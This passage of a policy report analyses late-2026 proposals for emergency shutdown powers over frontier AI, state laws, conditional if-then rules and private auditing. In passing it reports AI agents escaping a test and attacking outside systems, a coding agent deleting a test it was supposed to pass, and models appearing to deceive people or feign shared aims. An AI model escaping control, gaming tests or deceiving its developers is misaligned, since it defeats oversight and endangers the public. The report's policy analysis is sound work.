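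| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | Secretary of Commerce |
| What must have happened | A "covered incident", such as a loss of control | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Which models | Those that cost over $100 million in computing and earned at least $500 million the year before from outside users | Those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including in internal use |
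| How long it lasts | No fixed end | 45 days at first, then 90, renewable only on a new finding |
| How a company can object | Petition within 48 hours, appeal to a federal court within 60 days; a petition does not suspend the order | Fast hearing, at which the government has to prove its case |
| Largest fine | $20 million a day for defying an order | $10 million a day per violation; wilful violations are crimes |

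From the day it became law, the Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, but the company would not be required to have a working off switch until the department issued a rule. The bill gives the department 90 days to do so and sets no fallback requirement if it is late. The quickest federal rule in the GAO's sample took about a year. The bill already lists what the switch must do, including stopping the model from running and cutting off its users, so Congress could easily prevent a longer delay by making those requirements binding on day 91, whether or not the rule was ready.

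The bill's fines may be too small for an emergency. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day. If an order stopped most of its sales, paying a fine of $20 million a day would be cheaper than obeying. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue. Few companies would defy a judge, but going to court takes time.

Abuse is a more serious worry. The Kill Switch Act defines loss of control to include a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This avoids SB 53's mistake of waiting until somebody is hurt, but it is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a test it was supposed to pass arguably qualifies, and an official with a grudge could probably find something similar at any large developer in any week. A shutdown order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the company could contest this only after shutting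 down. If the department ignored its petition for five days, the petition would fail automatically.

The FRONTIER Act has better safeguards than the Kill Switch Act, since its orders expire and the government carries the burden of proof. But Commerce might not learn of a danger in time. Independent assessors of the largest developers, about five companies, would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the department within 72 hours. Other developers would report incidents to an under secretary who has no duty to pass them on. The bill also gives nobody the power to demand documents, whereas the Kill Switch Act gives Homeland Security subpoena power.

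Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises a practical question about all such proposals, whether anyone has rehearsed the shutdown. Hospitals or power companies may depend on the model by the time an emergency comes. The Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security to consider this risk when it writes its rule, and suggests moving such users to a backup or an older version of the model. A company that had never practised such a move would have to learn how during the emergency.

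### A bill written before the attack

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and news reports linked the two. Yet the bill might not have covered the attack. It excludes whatever happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left that environment. It would be harder to argue that the company was offering an unreleased model to others.

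The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so the sponsors had a text ready when the news broke. Writing a draft in advance saves months, but the draft may address a different emergency from the one that occurs.

Legislators can write a bill quickly without being careless. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a long discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published seven weeks earlier, and Canary credits the sponsors with real improvements in that time. The draft exempted developers with little revenue, however large their models. The bill requires every developer to report incidents from the day it passes the computing threshold, and shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. It also counts a model's escape from its developer's control as an incident even if nobody has been hurt.

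But in those seven weeks the sponsors also lost the draft's strong protections for whistleblowers. The bill has none, so an employee could report a danger through its confidential channel and then be fired for it. The bill also provides no money for the office that would run the system. These are ordinary drafting faults that a committee could fix quickly, if the bill reaches one willing to do so.

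### Letting others enforce the law

A law can also start working sooner if somebody who already has staff can enforce it. New York had to set up an office before its law could apply, whereas California's attorney general sued OpenAI within four months of the attack. Kornbluh suggests that Congress let state attorneys general enforce federal AI rules, as they already enforce the federal law on children's privacy online. A law could also let citizens sue, as many environmental laws do.

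Citizen suits can target a company that breaks a rule or an agency that misses a deadline. They would probably work better against late agencies than against AI developers. Federal courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury of their own. Someone who lives beside a leaking landfill can show one, but someone who fears what a model might do inside a data centre would struggle to. Citizens also can't sue over an incident they don't know about.

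State attorneys general have subpoenas, staff and less trouble getting into court, but Congress can undercut their power to enforce a law in the same bill that grants it. Under Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, states could have sought penalties from AI companies, but the federal government could have frozen and overridden any such lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An administration could therefore have protected a company from a strong state lawsuit by filing a weak one itself.

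### What is before Congress

All the federal proposals were a long way from becoming law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do soonest | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Allow shutdown orders at once | In committee since July |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Require incident reports from every developer above the threshold | Introduced in July; sponsor has described changes but not published them as bill text |
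| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Not settled | Outline |
| Casar and Sanders | Ban recursive self-improvement | Proposal |
| Kelly | Publish safety standards within six months | Framework |
| Baird's commission | Report to Congress within six months | Proposed in an article |

The SAFE AI Act is probably the most ambitious of the bipartisan proposals. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose fines, create a targeted emergency power, and leave states free to go further (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Kornbluh adds that government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use, and that developers would be liable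 for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. The check on internal use would close a gap in most existing laws. However, the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the wording, which is where SB 53 went wrong.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would ban recursive self-improvement. A ban is the fastest kind of rule because no agency has to write standards first. But this one would need an exact definition of a process that happens by degrees. If the law banned only AI that designs its successor with no human input, a company could avoid the ban by keeping one researcher involved. Banning AI from contributing to AI research at all would outlaw what the leading developers do every day. A workable definition would fall between these two, and Congress would have to write it or leave it to an agency, which would bring back the delay.

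Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US Commerce Secretary, thinks Congress isn't ready to choose between such bills. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, company representatives and independent experts, with six months to make a first report. It would consider what the federal government should do, what developers and their customers are responsible for, how regulators should get information, and which agreements with other countries, including China, are most urgent. Baird made the proposal in October so that the new Congress would have a report by spring.

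The 9/11 Commission, Baird's main precedent, led to a major reform of the intelligence agencies, but slowly. Congress created it more than a year after the attacks, and the reform became law in December 2004, 39 months after them. A better precedent for speed is the private task force that Baird's former employer, the Markle Foundation, convened in April 2002. It produced a blueprint within six months, and agencies began to adopt its ideas before the 9/11 Commission had finished. Baird also wants some measures straight away, such as independent reviewers inside the companies, so the proposed commission need not delay everything else. Legislators could still cite the commission as a respectable reason to wait.

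### What the elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). They will choose which AI bills get hearings and votes. House Democrats elected Lieu as chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House.

The elections probably matter most for preemption. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu accepts that federal rules may override weaker state rules but would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter ones. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws that protect people better. If that version prevails, slow or weak federal rules would do much less damage.

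Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse when the old Congress ends, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed in the few weeks before that date, while Republicans still control both houses.

After the elections, Donald Trump can still veto any of these proposals, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. On a visit to China in November, Trump said the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, according to Kornbluh.

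Trump's term runs until January 2029, about 25 months from now. In the simple model from the chapter on timing, with a median arrival 15 months away, the chance that transformative AI arrives before the next president does is

$$1 - 2^{-25/15} \approx 69\%.$$

With a median of 60 months, it is about 25%. People with the shortest timelines therefore can't plan on waiting for another president. They need a bill that this one will sign or that two-thirds of Congress will pass over his veto.

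The president's approval also matters after a bill becomes law. Both emergency powers belong to cabinet secretaries whom the president can dismiss, and the Kill Switch Act says only that the secretary "may" give an order. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies too, so giving the power to an independent commission would offer less protection than it once did. This strengthens the case for duties in the statute and for enforcement by the states, since neither depends much on who is president. Trump might accept an emergency power more readily than standing duties because he would control it, but anyone worried about abuse would prefer standing duties.

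### California's next law

California's government has moved faster than Washington. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and to reconsider a "kill switch", which was in a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November, after about two months of work. The working group that Newsom convened after the veto took about nine months.

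According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set minimum standards for all AI developers instead of letting each company write its own. Independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have a verified way to shut a model down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.

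The most novel recommendation is a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. This is more flexible than the ban that Casar and Sanders want, because officials could move the limit as they learned more. Officials would need to know how much of a company's research was done by AI, and the report also calls for transparency about that. To check what companies disclosed, the state would need people with skills and access like those METR had at Anthropic.

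None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign the bill. Under California's constitution, an ordinary law passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, even if the governor signs it in March. An urgency statute takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs the votes of two-thirds of the members of each house (54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate). The governor can also call a special session, where laws need only an ordinary majority and take effect on the 91st day after the session ends.

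The new legislature first meets on 7 December 2026, so a member could introduce a bill that day. Committees must normally wait 30 days before hearing it. The table assumes that a determined legislature could finish by the end of March, and that a bill on the usual schedule would reach the governor in September and become law by mid-October. The last two columns use the same simple model as before.

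| Route | In force | Months from now | In time if the median is 15 months | In time if it is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency statute, signed in March | End of March 2027 | 4 | 83% | 95% |
| Special session, ending in March | End of June 2027 | 7 | 72% | 92% |
| Urgency statute, signed in October | Mid-October 2027 | 10 | 63% | 89% |
| Ordinary law | 1 January 2028 | 13 | 55% | 86% |

If a bill moves at the usual pace, an urgency clause brings it into effect less than three months sooner. Passing the bill early saves much more time, but only if it has an urgency clause or passes in a special session. On the shortest timelines, combining early passage with an urgency clause raises the chance that the law takes effect in time by 28 percentage points, which is more than any of the federal proposals can plausibly offer.

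A two-thirds vote is hard to reach, even though Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses in the last legislature. SB 1047 got 32 votes in the Senate in 2024 but fewer than 50 in the Assembly, so it would have failed as an urgency bill. The constitution also bars urgency statutes from creating an office or changing an office's duties, which could rule out a new AI regulator and perhaps some new powers for existing officials.

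It might be best to split the report's recommendations into two bills. An urgency statute could broaden SB 53's definition of an incident and require developers to prove that they can shut their models down, neither of which needs a new office. Standards, licensed auditors and the cap on recursive self-improvement would take officials months to prepare anyway, so they could go into an ordinary bill. Legislators might, however, pass the easier urgency statute and lose interest in the second bill.

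### Surviving a legal challenge

A law that passes quickly can still be delayed in court, because judges can suspend it while they decide whether it is valid, which may take a year or more. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, has won several orders suspending state internet laws on free speech grounds. An AI developer could similarly argue that a duty to publish safety information forces it to speak, or that a shutdown order denies it due process.

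A law drafted to take effect quickly can avoid some legal challenges. When an agency writes a rule, companies can argue that the agency exceeded its powers or ignored their comments, and courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law. Companies can't make those arguments against a duty that Congress has written out in full. The duty can still be unconstitutional, though a requirement to report confidentially to officials is probably easier to defend than a requirement to publish.

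In California, companies can also block a law without going to court. If opponents collect enough signatures within 90 days of a law's enactment, the law is suspended until voters decide on it. Fast-food companies did this to a state labour law in 2022. An ordinary AI law signed in October 2027 could be on hold until the election of November 2028, and the companies it covers could easily afford the campaign. Urgency statutes are exempt from this procedure, and that exemption may matter more than their earlier start date.

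The FRONTIER Act would override the laws in California, New York and Illinois and replace them with federal duties, but nothing in it makes the override depend on those duties. Canary warns that if a court struck down the duties on free speech grounds, the override could survive, leaving developers with neither state nor federal transparency rules to follow. Canary thinks one extra sentence would prevent this, by ending the override if the duties are struck down.

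## Should governments build capacity now and regulate later?

The emergency bills before Congress would let officials shut down a frontier model before the government has many people who can judge whether it is dangerous. Winter and Bullock would build that ability first. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and invest in the staff, information and legal powers needed to regulate well later. They call this strategy "radical optionality" because of the large sums it would spend to keep choices open.

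### The argument for preparing first

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society can best handle them.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Building institutions that can provide this oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

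If nobody knows what a detailed rule should cover, a rule written today will probably be wrong. Doing nothing would also be a mistake, because the government will have to step in at some point. That leaves preparation, which has to start early because it is slow. The argument also depends on a claim that Winter and Bullock make explicitly, that some measures reduce risk with almost no harm to innovation. If every useful measure slowed companies down, preparing would involve the same trade-off as regulating.

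The essay argues that leaving AI to the market fails even by libertarian standards, because an unprepared government won't stay out of AI forever. Once officials realise how much is changing, they may rush to impose harsh or clumsy rules that hurt companies without protecting the public. The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, two months after the essay appeared, fit this prediction well.

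At the other extreme, a strict precautionary principle would ban any risky activity until somebody proved it safe, which would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Some scholars defend this where extinction is possible, because even a small chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits might also be infinite, since AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They then rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. This is the weakest step in the essay, because people can only look back on technologies that humanity survived, so the record provides little evidence about one that might kill everybody.

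Proponents of building capacity first have a better argument to offer people who still want strict rules. Strict rules have no realistic chance of passing soon in the United States or Europe, but preparatory measures might pass, and they would make a strict regime work better if one ever came. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026), a podcast discussion, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock also warned that Europe could adopt precautionary rules without the expertise to enforce them.

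The case for almost unlimited spending is a calculation of expected value. A measure that costs $c$ and has a probability $p$ of producing a benefit worth $V$ is worthwhile if

$$pV > c.$$

Winter and Bullock imagine a measure with a 95% chance of being useless. If it cost $84 million a year, the benefit if the measure worked would have to be worth about $1.7 billion to break even. They say such spending would pay for itself a thousand times over, which would require a benefit of about $1.7 trillion, or roughly 1.5% of annual world output. A benefit that large is plausible for anything that noticeably improves a transition as large as the industrial revolution.

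But the same calculation would justify almost any measure, so a government can't use it to decide which one to fund first. It also assumes that the worst outcome is wasted money. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but the formula doesn't include the risk that a later government misuses a testing agency.

### What the money would buy

| Measure now | What it would let a government do later |
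|---|---|
| Companies publish their safety policies | Draw on outside researchers who have already studied them |
| Companies send officials confidential reports | Write rules based on test results and security details that companies can't safely publish |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Learn of dangers that a company has kept quiet |
| Secure channels between agencies and with allies | Coordinate in an emergency without first settling who may see what |
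| Government tests of frontier models | Check a company's claims using experienced staff |
| Hiring more experts than current work requires | Act quickly when a serious threat appears |
| Security standards for developers | Keep a dangerous model out of foreign hands while deciding what to do about it |
| Definitions an agency can update | Change which companies a law covers without passing another law |

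California and New York already require AI companies to publish safety information. Winter and Bullock would leave confidential reporting mainly to the federal government, because states generally can't handle such sensitive information securely. They would then add audits to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

California's general whistleblower law might not protect an employee who reported a plan to release, without warning, a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, because such a release would probably have been legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, would protect anyone who tells the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

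Winter and Bullock would start with voluntary security standards and then make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Defense Department does with its suppliers' cybersecurity. They would also create a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency.

SB 1047's fixed cost threshold would have gone out of date as the technology changed. To avoid this, a legislature could let an agency define "frontier model" and revise the definition. However, the flexibility has to cover the right parts of the law. The EU's AI Act lets officials update many details, but not the decision to regulate models rather than the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one and taken on all the duties that come with it.

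Winter and Bullock concede that this gives unelected officials a lot of power. They would limit that power by narrowing what the agency may decide and making it answer to elected politicians. They are probably too optimistic about how quickly an agency would act, since federal rules often take years, though an agency in a hurry can move much faster. The power to widen a definition also lets an agency narrow it until it covers nobody, which would be harder with a fixed threshold.

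### How a conditional rule works

Winter and Bullock briefly mention another flexible tool, the conditional rule, which sets out a duty in advance that applies only once a stated trigger occurs. Painter (2025) explains in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that people who think dangerous AI is decades away can accept such a rule because, if they are right, it will never require anything. The rule also provides a plan for people who expect dangerous AI next year. Painter is policy director at METR, which helped develop the idea in 2023.

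Holden Karnofsky works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It concerns AI that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. As a law, it would have four parts:

1. **Trigger.** The model can give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
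2. **Measurement.** Nobody can run the real experiment, so testers use substitutes. They might give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or ask the model questions that an expert could answer.
3. **Duty.** The developer may offer the model only in ways that stop even a determined user from getting the advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do this may not release the model or even keep it.
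4. **Decision.** Somebody has to declare that the model has met the trigger. Under the companies' voluntary policies, the company decides. Under a law, it could be an agency or an approved auditor.

If a legislature replaced the 10% figure with "substantially helps", the developer could say that its model only repeats what is in textbooks, the agency could disagree, and the duty would not begin until they settled the argument. A precise figure could still be disputed, because no test can distinguish an 8% chance from a 12% one. Reviewing its own conditional policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act too.

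Tests can also miss the capability if the testers write poor prompts or don't give the model the right tools. The model may then succeed for a user who prompts or equips it better. Anthropic's models, by contrast, passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

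Harder tests are expensive to write. Painter describes a set of AI research tasks that METR designed to take a human expert eight hours. In early 2025, AI systems already did about as well on them as the humans did in their first two hours. Painter expected it to become steadily harder to show that a model couldn't do something dangerous.

Even if the test works, the required safeguard may not exist yet. Anthropic cites a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A rule that required such security would in effect order the developer to stop, so everyone involved would have a reason to decide that the model hasn't triggered the rule. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic admitted its earlier policy had created this incentive. The company has since dropped its commitment to pause.

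The usual solution is to set the trigger early, well below the dangerous level. Suppose the relevant ability grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and testing a model and building the safeguard take $L$ years altogether. For the safeguard to be ready in time, the trigger has to be at a fraction

$$f = g^{-L}$$

of the dangerous level. If ability triples each year, and testing takes six months and the safeguard another twelve, the trigger has to be at about a fifth of that level. If progress doubles in speed, so that ability grows ninefold a year, it has to be at one twenty-seventh. The eighteen months are an assumption, but Anthropic took twenty from publishing its first policy in September 2023 to applying its stricter safeguards in May 2025. A trigger that low would also restrict many harmless models, and people who think the danger is far off would no longer get the rule for free.

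A statute could fix some of these problems by giving the decision to someone other than the developer and binding competitors equally, so no company would lose its lead by admitting that its model had met the trigger. It could also use triggers that are easier to observe. Painter suggests incident reports and measures of how people use AI. Officials could agree much more easily that agents had escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, than on what a model could do for a novice. But a trigger based on incidents applies only after something has gone wrong.

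In September 2024, Karnofsky thought conditional rules might be mature enough for regulation in about two years, but warned they might not be ready if AI advanced very fast. Those two years have passed, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the measurements are still not good enough.

### What survives if there are only one or two years?

Winter and Bullock base their argument on the possibility that transformative AI arrives within ten years, and Bullock (2026) uses fifteen in a shorter version. If it arrives in one or two years, their assumption that capacity takes years to build counts against their strategy. Suppose a government needs three years to build capacity and a fourth to pass a law. In the simple exponential model of arrival times, the law has a 76% chance of taking effect before transformative AI arrives if the median arrival is ten years away, but only an 11% chance if it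 is 15 months away. If the government passed the law in one year without building capacity first, those chances would be 93% and 57%.

Winter and Bullock don't insist on finishing the preparations before passing any law, so this criticism is a little unfair to them. Building capacity can also take less than three years. In April 2023, the British government announced the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. By May 2024, the institute had published test results showing how easily users could get around the safeguards on leading models.

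The United States already has a testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which has been renamed twice. It mainly lacks money and authority. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million, including part of a loan. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and one able to do everything the Trump administration has assigned to it would need $84 million.

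Neither sum is large for a government, but Congress has not moved towards the higher one. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is less than the $27 million the president requested in his budget. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

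The administration could find the money faster without going through Congress. The centre's parent agency has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that about 70% of it is flexible. Closing the gap between $15 million and $84 million would take about 9% of the flexible part. Other agencies could also lend staff, though IFP thinks loans and other small stopgaps would not be enough even for the minimal version.

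Much of the strategy would still work if transformative AI were two years away. Whistleblower protection could take effect the day it became law, as long as someone competent was there to receive the reports. Confidential reporting could start nearly as fast, since developers already have most of the information. Borrowed staff could help within months. Better tests, security against foreign states and definitions that depend on new agency rules would probably come too late. Congress could still pass a conditional rule now, but the rule would have to rely on existing tests and safeguards.

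Expertise also achieves little if nobody has to listen to it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable model days before export controls took it offline in June. Its findings apparently had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. IFP describes similar confusion over Claude Mythos. Weeks after Anthropic released the model, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still didn't have access to it, despite more than a year of warnings that AI was approaching the model's level of hacking skill.

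Winter and Bullock accept that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Transformative AI is arguably imminent on the shortest forecasts, but METR rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models as low. Winter and Bullock don't explain how officials should weigh such evidence. Radical optionality is therefore a kind of conditional rule whose condition is vague, and a reader who accepts all four assumptions could reasonably conclude that binding rules are already needed.

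### Who benefits from waiting?

Critics suspect that the strategy suits AI companies because it spares them heavy rules now, and the later rules may never come. Companies do like parts of it. No company that would have had to report to the government under the Biden administration's proposal objected to the basic idea, and some leading developers have asked for compulsory audits.

Bullock replies that companies and the public both gain from competent regulators. If rapid progress frightened voters into demanding rules, companies would prefer officials who could write narrow ones. Winter and Bullock also argue that private firms can't be left to weigh the risks alone, because they put their shareholders' interests ahead of the public's.

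This answers the charge that the strategy is a favour to industry. But the federal government has avoided heavy rules, which costs nothing, while mostly leaving out the spending that is supposed to justify avoiding them. Winter and Bullock can't fairly be blamed for a policy they didn't recommend. Still, politicians find avoiding rules the easiest half of the strategy to adopt, and doing so without the spending may be worse than either a modest law or serious preparation.

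### Would anyone recognise the moment to act?

One reader of AI Frontiers, the newsletter that published Bullock's article, commented that optionality "assumes you'll know when to exercise the option". The reader gave examples of small harms, such as a loan priced 0.4% too high, that nobody would sue over but that add up across millions of decisions. Conditional rules don't help much with such harms. Karnofsky says these rules work best for a few distinct catastrophes and may not suit risks that build up through many smaller incidents.

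Sudden dangers can be missed too. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes what someone in 2020 might have chosen as a reason to pause AI development, such as a model that appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because it is easy to invent a trigger after the event. Still, people get used to each new ability as it arrives, and a government that waits for an unmistakable signal may keep dismissing each warning it gets.

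Bullock admits that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. The essay's best reply is that well-informed officials with experienced staff are more likely to notice in time. That seems right, but officials who notice the danger may still not act. In *Transformer*, Bullock says change may come in bursts, with nothing happening for a while until "some scary thing happens" and Congress suddenly wants a much stronger testing centre. Congress could then provide money quickly, but the new staff would arrive after the scare.

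### What if the government misuses its new abilities?

A government that is better at controlling AI companies could also use that power to entrench itself or punish its enemies. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because of this objection. They think the Department of War appeared to misuse its powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. But in a real emergency, a president might need those same powers, such as the power to shut a company out of defence supply chains or force it to change a model.

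They offer two ways to reduce the risk. Governments could choose to build abilities that protect citizens without making it equally easy to oppress them, such as expertise in testing models. Legislatures could also forbid officials to use AI that would carry out illegal orders, once reliable tests for that exist. The essay relies on oversight by Congress and the White House to keep regulators from looking for excuses to use their powers.

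Events at the testing centre suggest that even a testing agency needs more protection than this. According to *Transformer*, the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

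By November the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). None of this proves that anyone altered a test result, but unpublished results can't help Congress, the states or outside researchers prepare. The White House is also poorly placed to protect the centre from pressure if it is applying pressure itself.

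The House committee's bill would make the centre harder to abolish and give its work a legal basis. Congress could also protect the staff's independence by requiring them to publish non-sensitive results by a fixed date and send the rest to both parties' members on the relevant committees. That would cost almost nothing and make it harder for a president to hide a finding that a model was dangerous.

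## Could auditors, insurers and courts keep up better than agencies?

The US government's AI testing centre is short of money, and the White House can stop it from publishing. Some people who want closer supervision of frontier developers would therefore move the detailed work out of government agencies. Private auditors, insurers and courts could do some of it, and so could AI systems that check whether a company follows the rules.

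### Private regulators with a licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and a co-author from Anthropic set out the best-known scheme in *Regulatory Markets*. The government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every AI developer has to hire one. The regulators choose their own methods, compete for customers, and can lose their licences if those customers miss the target. Legislators only have to agree on the target, and a private regulator can change its tests as fast as the technology changes.

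Judging private regulators by their customers' safety records would suit self-driving cars, which crash often enough for officials to compare one regulator's customers with another's. It would work badly for catastrophes because they are rare. Suppose the government tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator lets its customers run ten times that risk. The chance that ten years pass without a catastrophe is $0.999^{10} \approx 99\%$ under a strict regulator and $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$ under the lax one. Officials would probably see the same clean record from both, while developers would prefer whichever was cheaper. To tell the regulators apart, officials would have to judge their methods, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

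*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system. A developer could ask a licensed private body to certify that it met a higher standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could no longer sue the developer for damages. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer.

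Ball compares AI to the telephone network. When a customer commits fraud by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. Lawsuits over misuse usually depend on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and Ball argues that it is hard to say what the maker of a human-level intelligence could not foresee. Ball would also regulate whole companies instead of individual models, which would bring companies' internal use of their models under supervision.

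The shield covers only misuse by customers. Ball thinks a developer should face liability if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, so the shield would not have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Companies therefore gain less from joining the more they worry about their own agents.

### What California passed

Governor Newsom signed two laws on private auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models or developers for safety. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only auditors on the register may sell audits that check whether an AI system complies with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

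Earlier versions of SB 813 were stronger. In July the bill would still have created a state commission on AI standards, according to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Another version, like Ball's proposal, offered developers protection from lawsuits. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers only a modest incentive to accept an audit, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

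Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed nine days later, brought two of the deadlines forward.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Approve the first one | None | None |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

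If the agency publishes its criteria on time and then needs six months to assess applicants, the first approved organisation could start work in November 2027, 11 months from now. In the simple model from the chapter on timing, the probability that this is soon enough is 60% if the median arrival of transformative AI is 15 months away, and 88% if it is 60 months away. Both new deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office, and the next governor could withdraw the order. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", but that seems a little early for California's approved organisations.

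Connecticut's pilot scheme lets officials approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it, according to AI Frontiers. Illinois provides for audits of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In Congress, the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have made auditors judge whether a developer's framework was good enough, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. However, the draft apparently had no way to make a company follow the auditors' advice.

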